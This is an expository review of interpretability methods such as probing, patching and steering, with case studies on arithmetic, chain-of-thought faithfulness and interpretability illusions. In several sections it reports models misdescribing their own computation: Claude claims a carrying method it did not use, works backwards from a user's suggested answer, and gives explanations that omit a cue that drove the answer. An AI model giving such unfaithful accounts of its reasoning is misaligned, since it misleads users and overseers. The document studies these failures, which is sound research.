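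### What each technique does

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised the whole sentence.

To *probe* for Texas, a researcher would run the model on many prompts about cities in Texas and California, and save the hidden state at one layer and token for each prompt. They would then train a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state whether a city is in Texas or California, and test it on new cities. If the classifier does well, the hidden state contains this information. But probing doesn't change anything in the model, so it shows only a correlation, and the later layers may not use this information.

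In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on the prompt with Dallas changed to Oakland, then copies one activation from that run into the run on the original prompt. If the output shifts from Austin towards Sacramento, that activation affects which capital the model names. Repeating this for other layers and tokens shows where the relevant information is at each layer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did a version of this experiment. They suppressed the parts of Claude's activations that represented Texas and switched on those that represented California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, since a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would have no separate representation of Texas to replace. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the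 model has both a two-step route and a shortcut.

*Steering* adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the hidden state, often at every token the model writes. The pattern might be the average hidden state for Californian cities minus the average for Texan ones, multiplied by a chosen strength. If the answers shift towards California, the pattern can influence them. Adding a large pattern can also damage the model's processing in general, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding an unrelated pattern of the same size.

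### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Texas experiment depended on knowing which activations to change. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a stand-in for Claude's MLPs that uses 30 million *features* instead of neurons. Only a few features are active at once, and many match something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". For a given prompt, they calculated which features influenced which others and drew the result as an *attribution graph*. The graph describes the stand-in, so they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by changing features in the original model.

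For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths.

| Path | One number | Both numbers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Near 57 | One near 36, one near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 9 | One ends in 6, one ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

Neither path alone gives the answer, but if "near 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 in that range ends in 5. This is the estimating method from the 47 + 38 example, found here in a deployed model. The model gets the final 5 from 6 and 9 by recalling a memorised entry from the table of one-digit sums, which many people have memorised too.

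Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to give the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. Claude wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same set of features as when it was given the sum alone. The conversational prompt had therefore not made the model switch to the carrying method it described.

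A researcher with access only to the text would have had little reason to infer the column method from the model's correct answers and its own account, though both would have seemed to favour it. Correct sums are equally likely under either method. The account is also about as likely under either, because the training text contains many explanations of carrying, and a model can reproduce one however it adds. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain by imitating such explanations, while they learn to add through a separate process.

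In this result, the model did the sum without writing anything down. If Claude had written out the columns before answering, it would have read each digit as it continued, and might then have actually used the written method. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so it is better evidence that the two paths exist than that there is no carry anywhere. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

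The researchers' most convincing causal test of the last-digit path used a citation in which the addition was implicit. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal publishes one volume a year, so adding the volume number to 1959, the year before its founding, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998, with the last digit changed to 8 as the hypothesis predicts. A specific wrong answer like this is much stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy. The same would have been true of a wrong answer matching the corrupted rule in the experiment with the addition algorithm.

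The same tools can also indicate whether written reasoning is accurate. In one problem, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, which the graph traced back to the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8.

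### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. They used arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" with no demonstrations, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then patched in activations from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", one attention head or MLP at a time.

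Let $r$ be the original answer (158) and $r'$ the answer to the other sum (38). If $P$ is a probability before patching and $P^*$ the same probability afterwards, the effect of a component is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

Suppose that patching one MLP raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers that of 158 from 0.90 to 0.30. The two terms are (0.04 − 0.01)/0.01 = 3 and (0.90 − 0.30)/0.30 = 2, and the effect is their average, 2.5. If patching a component changes neither probability, its effect is zero.

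Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one of the numbers or the operator to the final token. The MLPs in the middle and later layers had large effects at that token. To check whether they had found the important components, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of all other components with averages. For Llama 3 8B, the remaining *circuit* preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. They call this proportion the circuit's faithfulness, which differs from the faithfulness of a chain of thought.

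In the same model, a probe could read the answer accurately only at the final token, and only from layer 16 onwards. The probe showed at which layer the answer first appeared, which the patching couldn't do. It couldn't show that the later layers used the answer, so the two methods were more useful together.

Within these later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) were enough for good performance on any one operation. Many followed a simple rule. For example, one neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made those numbers more likely. Other neurons responded to a property of one number, such as whether it is even. Each neuron makes the right answer slightly more likely, and for 226 − 68 their combined effect favours 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a *bag of heuristics*, and could assign 91% of the most important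 neurons to such rules.

They then tested whether the rules predicted which neurons the model needed for a given sum. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. In a second test, they switched off neurons whose rules applied to the numbers in each sum. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the rules had probably not replaced an earlier method.

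Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The evidence against memorised answers is good, since the same neurons help with many different sums. The line between heuristics and an algorithm is less clear. Rules for a rough range and an exact last digit would together make a sound algorithm if every rule worked reliably, so the main reason to call them heuristics is that they are unreliable. When Llama 3 8B made mistakes, more of the relevant neurons applied to the sum than when it was right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

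Both studies found that some parts of the network respond to ranges and others to digits. In Claude, however, the features feed into each other in a definite order, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection. The difference may come from the models or from the methods, because one study follows a single prompt in detail and the other averages over hundreds. Nikankin and colleagues also note that their models process a number such as 226 as one token. A model that processes one digit at a time might well add by columns, so it is too broad to conclude that language models in general add by heuristics.

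### The same components at different strengths

A language model can get arithmetic answers right through an unexpected mechanism. Differences in accuracy are just as easy to misread. Llama 3.1 8B can be four times as accurate with one prompt as with another when asked for the opposites of the same words, which naturally suggests that the two prompts trigger different processes.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Some prompts described the task ("The capital city of Japan is") and others gave examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). For each attention head, the researchers identified the words its output made most likely. For some heads, which they call *lexical task heads*, these words described the task instead of giving an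 answer. One head in layer 16 produced variants of "cities" for both kinds of prompt about capitals, and variants of "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. A head qualifies if, for at least 10% of the prompts, one of its top ten words is on a list of task words. This criterion is fairly loose, so the overlap doesn't by itself prove that the heads do the same job in both cases.

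Patching provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over many prompts, which removes the details of any particular country, and copied them into a prompt that said only "Japan:". Activations from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads therefore carry much the same signal about the task in both kinds of prompt.

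Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and did so more strongly. Adding demonstrations had a similar effect, and in 14 of the 17 tasks the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy. These are correlations, but the researchers also replaced the heads' activations in failed prompts with stronger ones from successful prompts. This corrected some of the failures and made other heads, which retrieve facts about the subject, more likely to produce the right fact.

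A model's answer can change without a change in its mechanism. If a new wording changes the model's answer from "Tokyo" to a wrong one, the model may still be taking the same steps, but with a signal that is now too weak to outweigh other associations. This matters for every experiment that rewords a prompt and concludes from the loss of a correct answer that the model has stopped using a procedure.

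Sometimes the components do change. One prompt gave the demonstrations "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", then asked the model to complete "Bluesmobile:". The researchers wanted the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". The second demonstration is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. Prompts with such an ambiguous example activated the heads for naming a product's country more strongly and the heads for naming its maker more weakly. A wrong answer can therefore come from a weak version of the intended process or from a competing process.

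The shared heads are only part of the mechanism. Activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions and examples use mostly different heads for another kind of internal task signal. Their own result shows that two prompts can share important components even when their accuracy differs, but not that everything else inside the model is the same for both.

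### An answer that exists before the reasoning

The experiments on written reasoning left open whether a model has settled on its answer before it starts to write, and internal methods can also address this question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such *pre-committed answers* in two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, all small. Every question had two possible answers. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a description, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

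Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers saved the hidden state at the colon, before the model had written anything. From 500 training questions, they averaged the states that led to a final "yes" and those that led to a final "no". The difference between the averages served as the probe:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly for a new question when the direction of the hidden state is closer to $w$. Cox and colleagues report the probe's *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. A probe no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

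They also edited the reasoning, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one test they replaced the reasoning with "...", and in the other they replaced it with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) | Probe AUC | Answers flipped, reasoning removed | Answers flipped, wrong reasoning |
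|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10 to 12 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to 24 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |
| Social judgement | −1 to 3 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 7 to 11 | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |

The probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly for anachronisms and social judgements, and quite well for sports. It did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy the most. This fits the idea that models work out such answers while they write.

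Removing the reasoning flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Both exceptions were on sports, where removal flipped 52% of answers for the larger Gemma model and 32% for the smallest Qwen model. Wrong reasoning flipped more answers than removal did in 19 of the 20 pairs. On anachronisms, it flipped more than half of every model's answers, although the models rarely needed reasoning to get those questions right.

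An experimenter who ran only the removal test on anachronisms would probably report that the models don't use their reasoning, while one who ran only the substitution test would report that the same models depend on it heavily. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but that contrary text can still override it. A good score on the question alone therefore doesn't show that a model will ignore reasoning when it is present.

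The removal test also can't show when the model formed its answer, because a model that reads the question and a row of dots can still compute the answer at the last moment. The middle Qwen model kept all 50 of its answers on logical deduction after the researchers removed the reasoning, but the probe's AUC was only 0.69. Either the answer was present before the reasoning in a form this simple probe couldn't detect, or the model computed it later. For the other tasks, the probe gives evidence about timing that the edits can't.

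### Steering the answer

A good probe score could still reflect something that plays no part in producing the answer. Cox and colleagues therefore turned the probe into an intervention. At each token $t$ that the model wrote, they added a multiple of $w$ to the hidden state $x_t$ at one layer:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative $\alpha$ towards "no". The experiment started with questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength in steps. For comparison, it also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$.

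Steering along $w$ flipped more answers than the random pushes did in all five models, and the difference was clearest in the two largest. The random pushes also flipped many answers, with rates that tended to level off at around 50%. Guessing on a two-choice question would produce the same rate, so the flip rate from steering along $w$ would have been hard to interpret without this baseline.

Steering also changed the models' reasoning. In one example, the unsteered model made a true statement about the footballer Lionel Messi and answered correctly. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered incorrectly. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, where a false premise supports the steered conclusion. In other cases, which they call *non-entailment*, the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed. One model repeated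 from the question that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

They argue that confabulation is evidence against a general breakdown, because the model has to pick a falsehood that fits the conclusion, and that non-entailment shows the answer changing independently of the written reasoning. These arguments apply to only part of the data. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, another model classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as *hallucination*, where the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. Over half of the sample therefore looks like damaged reasoning, and the share of such cases grew with the strength of the push.

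Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that they steered the model at every token, including those in which it stated its answer, so part of the effect may come from directly changing the probability of the words "yes" and "no". Stopping the steering before the final sentence would test this. The experiment shows that amplifying a pattern present before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the pattern normally decides the answer without amplification.

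The pattern may represent a general concept rather than "my answer is yes". When the researchers translated it into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The model may encode straight away that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, which is enough for an observer to predict its answer. Whether that counts as having committed to an answer depends partly on how commitment is defined.

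Results for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, were much weaker. The probe worked well only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly any more answers than the random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models compute more of the answer while they write. This evidence comes from only one model, but it is a good reason not to apply the main result to reasoning models in general.

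### Failed reasoning with usable hidden states

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used patching to examine wrong answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 GSM8K test problems twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of a single token in the written reasoning into the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

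| Share of problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct with answer only | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Patching produced the right answer even for most problems that the model had got wrong with reasoning. Llama had got about 200 problems wrong this way, and all but six had at least one successful patch. A wrong final answer therefore did not show that the model's hidden states had nothing useful for solving the problem. A researcher who saw only the text of a failed attempt could easily have concluded that the necessary computation was absent.

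The last row of the table makes the information look easier to find than it was. The researchers tried every token in the reasoning at every second layer, so a chain of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 attempts, and a single success is enough to count. At Llama's best layer, an average of 33% of patches worked. Successful patches were much rarer when the original reasoning had failed. If we compare a problem that Llama got right with reasoning to one that it got wrong, the problem it got right has the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time.

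As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size. Only 20.7% of those patches still worked, so the content of the states usually mattered. But the 20.7% is a share of patches, while the 99.5% is a share of problems. With thousands of attempts at each problem, patching in random states might also solve many of the problems.

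It is also unclear whether the useful states contained the solution, because the model could still read the question and write up to 400 tokens after the patch. A state from the middle of some reasoning may simply have made it start reasoning again, despite the instruction to give only the answer. The results for Llama fit this explanation quite well. Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when they led it to write out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when they led to a bare answer, hardly better than the 8.7% it scored without a patch. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, and the model can't have finished most problems by then.

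Mehrafarin and colleagues interpret the early states as carrying information that needs room to develop into a solution. That is possible, but a state taken from the reasoning about a different problem would be a more informative control than random numbers. If it worked as well as a state from the same problem, the patch would only be restarting the reasoning, whereas a much lower success rate would mean that the failed reasoning contained something specific to its own problem.

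## How interventions inside the network can mislead

A patch can produce the right answer for a reason the researcher didn't intend. Mehrafarin and colleagues got correct answers by copying states from failed reasoning, but the patches may only have restarted the reasoning. Other researchers have found more general ways an internal intervention can have the predicted effect even though the explanation behind the prediction is wrong.

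### A patch along an unused route

Patching a whole component replaces everything it carries. To find where a model represents a single quantity, such as the order of two names, researchers often patch only one direction. The numbers in an activation act as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Patching moves the point along the chosen direction until it is level with the point from another run, and leaves everything else alone. If $a$ is the current activation, $b$ the one from the other run and $v$ a direction of length 1, then

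$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v \cdot b - v \cdot a)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can produce the expected output even when the network normally makes no use of the direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

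The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
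| Input 1, patched along the diagonal of the first two units | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the difference between the two inputs comes from the first unit. The diagonal direction turns half of that difference into activity in the second unit, which changes the output. A researcher who saw only the 5 might conclude that this direction carries the input, although neither unit affects the output in an ordinary run.

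Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had traced this to attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed almost nothing. But *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which optimizes a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired, found a direction in that MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. A search like this can therefore create the variable it was meant to find. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether, because it also found a direction in the main hidden state that passed further tests.

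Patching along a direction in an MLP's activations can mislead when the effect depends on a part of the direction that has no connection to the output. One way to check is to remove the part that the MLP's output weights ignore and patch along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, it depended on the removed part.

### Illusion or discovery

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as real facts about how a network represents things. They argue that activations normally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so even a direction that really carries the signal will usually have a component with no effect on those layers.

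They apply the check to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as the carrier. Removing the ignored part changes the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this new direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check would wrongly reject the third unit.

The direction left by this calculation is shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. Rescaling it brings the output to 5, so the third unit passes, although Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse. After rescaling, however, the misleading diagonal direction passes too. The toy network's output depends on only one combination of hidden units, so every direction leaves the same remainder. A real MLP has many outputs, which give the check more information, but the toy network can't show that the check works.

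The two groups also measure success differently. In one GPT-2 result, patching a direction in the MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, but produced the predicted change of answer only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues call this a failure to find any relevant structure, because 4.2% is so far below GPT-2's 91.6% accuracy on the task. In their own tests, DAS produced the predicted change 70% of the time in the main hidden state. But GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, so losing 46.7% of that preference would still leave the right name favoured by about 6 to 1. The MLP direction clearly can influence the output, even if it is unlikely to be the main carrier of the relevant information.

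Their objection to a further experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that only returns the other fact's answer would pass. Any intervention fitted to data needs testing on new cases, just as a probe does.

Both groups agree that the patches change the output. Whether the direction counts as an illusion hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know how the unpatched model works. The toy network can produce a 5 through its second unit, but it never uses that unit to copy an ordinary input.

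### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers often confirm that a part of a model stores something by changing that part and checking that the model's behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a change in behaviour is evidence of where the model stores it.

Researchers can locate facts in a model with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They add random noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, which in one example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original states at a few layers. If this brings back much of the lost probability, those layers carry information about the fact.

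To change facts, Hase and colleagues used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP. For example, an edit might make GPT-J place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. ROME's designers had used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J knew.

At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

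These percentages make the result look more decisive than it is. Edits achieved over 96% of the greatest possible change at every layer tested except the last, so little variation was left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation (58.5% on average), and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

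They conclude that tracing indicates where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing indicates where a change can override it. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm the tracing results, though they may well be right.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes, so an edit can work through a dormant route even if the edited layer didn't store the fact. Hase and colleagues tested two models, each with at most 6 billion weights, on short factual sentences, and warn against assuming that other kinds of knowledge behave the same way.

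### Information a model may not use

Probing has the opposite weakness, since a probe can detect information that has no effect on the output. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) measured the gap between what probes can detect and what affects the output during the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. At each of eight checkpoints, Xun trained probes to predict the answers to several kinds of task, then steered the model along each probe's direction. Xun compared the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions.

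The probes were nearly perfect from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, with an AUC of at least 0.99 for every model. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the right answer less likely in four and helped in only one.

Xun's subtitle claims that representations become readable before they become causal, but the steering results don't show them becoming causal. With 48 comparisons, chance alone would put about one above the threshold for a helpful effect. The models' answers are better evidence of a delay. The largest model's scores for possible answers were barely better than chance at first (AUC 0.524) and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, long after a probe could read the answer.

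The early scores may also be high because the words of the prompt give away the target. A probe could then read the target from a network that has learned almost nothing. Testing the probes on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the score comes from the prompt alone.

If steering fails, the model may still have used the information. Xun describes the intervention as deliberately weak because it changes the network in one place along one direction, and a direction that works well for reading information may work poorly for changing it. Xun also preregistered two hypotheses about how these abilities develop with model size and training time, and the results for both were indeterminate.

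### Searching for the carry

Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a carry when Claude added two numbers without writing anything down. One might expect to find a carry when a model writes out the columns. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for one in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of its later training.

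Probes could read the carry from the model's activations, and the next step was to change it. Suppose the model is adding 347 + 238, where the units column carries a 1 to the tens, and the researcher patches in activations from 341 + 238, where it carries 0. If the patch changes only the carry, the answer should go from 585 to 575. Dalton used matched pairs of this kind and counted a patch as successful only if the affected digit changed as predicted and all the others stayed the same.

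Steering along the probe directions, DAS and ordinary activation patching all failed to control the carry reliably. DAS produced the predicted answer for 1 of 64 new pairs at an early checkpoint and 8 of 64 in the finished model. Activation patching, applied at layer 27 to the eight tokens before the relevant calculation, never produced the predicted answer.

Dalton doesn't infer from the null results that the model has no carry. The computation might be spread across many places, or the model might represent the carry in a form that these methods can't change. The results are equally compatible with choosing the wrong location, searching inadequately, or wrongly assuming that the model uses a textbook carry.

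When Dalton blocked the finished model's access to statements about carries in its written reasoning, the model's later predictions changed more than when he blocked random passages. The model may therefore get the carry from its own text, and a patch at one layer could leave other copies of that information intact. Dalton's experiments don't test this directly.

### Skills that fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) investigated why models failed to combine simple operations. It taught them each operation through a *soft prompt*, a short block of learned numbers that takes the place of words in the prompt. One block makes the model shift a string of digits to the left, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782, and another makes it swap neighbouring digits. Each block usually worked well alone, but with both in one prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with at least 88.2%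 when the model applied them in two separate runs.

The researchers then tried to find where the combination broke down:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy in a state from a run where the skill worked | Accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases |
| Replace the selected states with averages | No change in any of 32 cases |
| Block early layers from reading the second skill | No recovery in any of 22 cases |
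| Search single places more widely in the 7-billion-weight model | Success in 1 of 8 cases, where the researchers had required 4 |

In 18 of the 19 cases in the first row, the copied state also worked better than one from the wrong skill. The paper concludes only that the intervention can restore the behaviour, not that the failure normally arises at that point. A state from a successful run may already contain the result of the missing step, so copying it could bypass the fault wherever it is.

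*When Skills Fail to Compose* therefore does not establish the cause. The skills might interfere through many small interactions, or in a part of the model the researchers didn't test, and some of the interventions may have disturbed the model in unintended ways. None of this affects the behavioural finding that the skills fail in combination.

### What would falsify a claim

Researchers can guard against some of these mistakes by deciding in advance which result would count against their claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for claims about how a model explains itself.

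The experiments use multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong answer. In three of the models, this cue made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, yet their explanations hardly ever mentioned it. The text of the explanation is the same whether the model uses the cue while writing but leaves it out, or invents a justification from the answer alone.

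Three kinds of internal evidence could suggest that the model uses the cue, and each needs its own control.

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Required control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | They matter for writing any text | Components of the same kind, in the same layers and of similar general importance |
| States copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign state would do so, or the copied states are misaligned | States from a run with a different cue, and from a neutral prompt of the same length |
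| A direction predicts which option the cue named | The model encodes the cue but doesn't use it | A direction fitted the same way to shuffled labels, and a random one that matches the usual spread of activations |

The second control showed that nearly all the effect came from the copying itself, not from the cue in the source run. Copied states moved the explanation's first-word probabilities by 0.194 when they came from a run with the same cue and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different one.

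The standard also requires researchers to choose where to intervene without looking at the intervention's effect, fix the criteria before seeing the test data, and measure the size of each edit. Erasures can differ greatly in size because each removes only the part of the state that lies along the erased direction.

One way to test whether Llama-3.2-3B uses the cue when it explains its answer is to erase the direction that predicts the cue and measure how the model's predictions for the start of the explanation change.

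| Question | Result | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cue affect the answer? | By 63.8 points | Yes |
| Does the direction predict the cue on new questions? | $R^2$ of 0.955, where 1 is perfect | Yes |
| Does erasing it have an effect? | 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself | Yes, weakly |
| Does it beat a random direction? | In all three repetitions | Yes |
| Do shuffled labels give less than half the effect? | They give 61% to 76% | No |
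| Are the erased amounts similar for real and shuffled labels? | The ratio is 0.83 to 1.04 | Yes |

The claim fails the shuffled-label control. A study with only the random-direction control would probably have reported a success. Under the standard, the claim is "not established", but this doesn't show that the explanation doesn't use the cue. The model could use the cue elsewhere or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

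The shuffled control may be too strict. Its directions come from the same differences between cues, but with the wrong labels, so erasing one may remove some real information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that shuffling also changes the structure of the data and describes the control as a stress test.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criteria when the intervention replaced the cue information instead of erasing it. But the real edit was about three times as large as the shuffled one and about twelve times as large as the random one, which could explain its greater effect. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so the test can't separate the effect of the cue's identity from the effect of that agreement.

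The shuffled-label control would be useful in other work, such as that of Cox and colleagues, who compared steering towards "yes" or "no" with steering in random directions. Steering along a direction fitted to shuffled "yes" and "no" labels would also help check whether their fitting procedure contributed to the effect.

### Shared and separate weaknesses

Tests of answers miss a cause when another part of the prompt can take its place, and interventions inside a network miss causes in the same way. Makelov and colleagues cite work on *backup* components, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables another component. Disabling the main component may then leave the answer unchanged, even though that component produced the answer in the ordinary run. Changing several components together can reveal this, but there are far too many combinations to try.

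Both kinds of test also depend on what the researcher thinks to try. If the demonstrated answers are never written backwards, the researcher can't tell whether a model that adds correctly has copied their format. Patching the carry at layer 27 reveals little about a carry that takes effect at layer 12.

Internal interventions can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the toy network, the first and third units are always equal and the second is always zero, so no input gives the patched state (3, 2, 1). Editing the prompt avoids this problem, because the model computes its activations from a real input, even if that input is as strange as a row of dots in place of reasoning. Any change in the answer is then a response to that text. A patch, however, may change the answer by creating a combination of activations that never occurs in use, so researchers should also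 check whether the patched state resembles those from ordinary runs.
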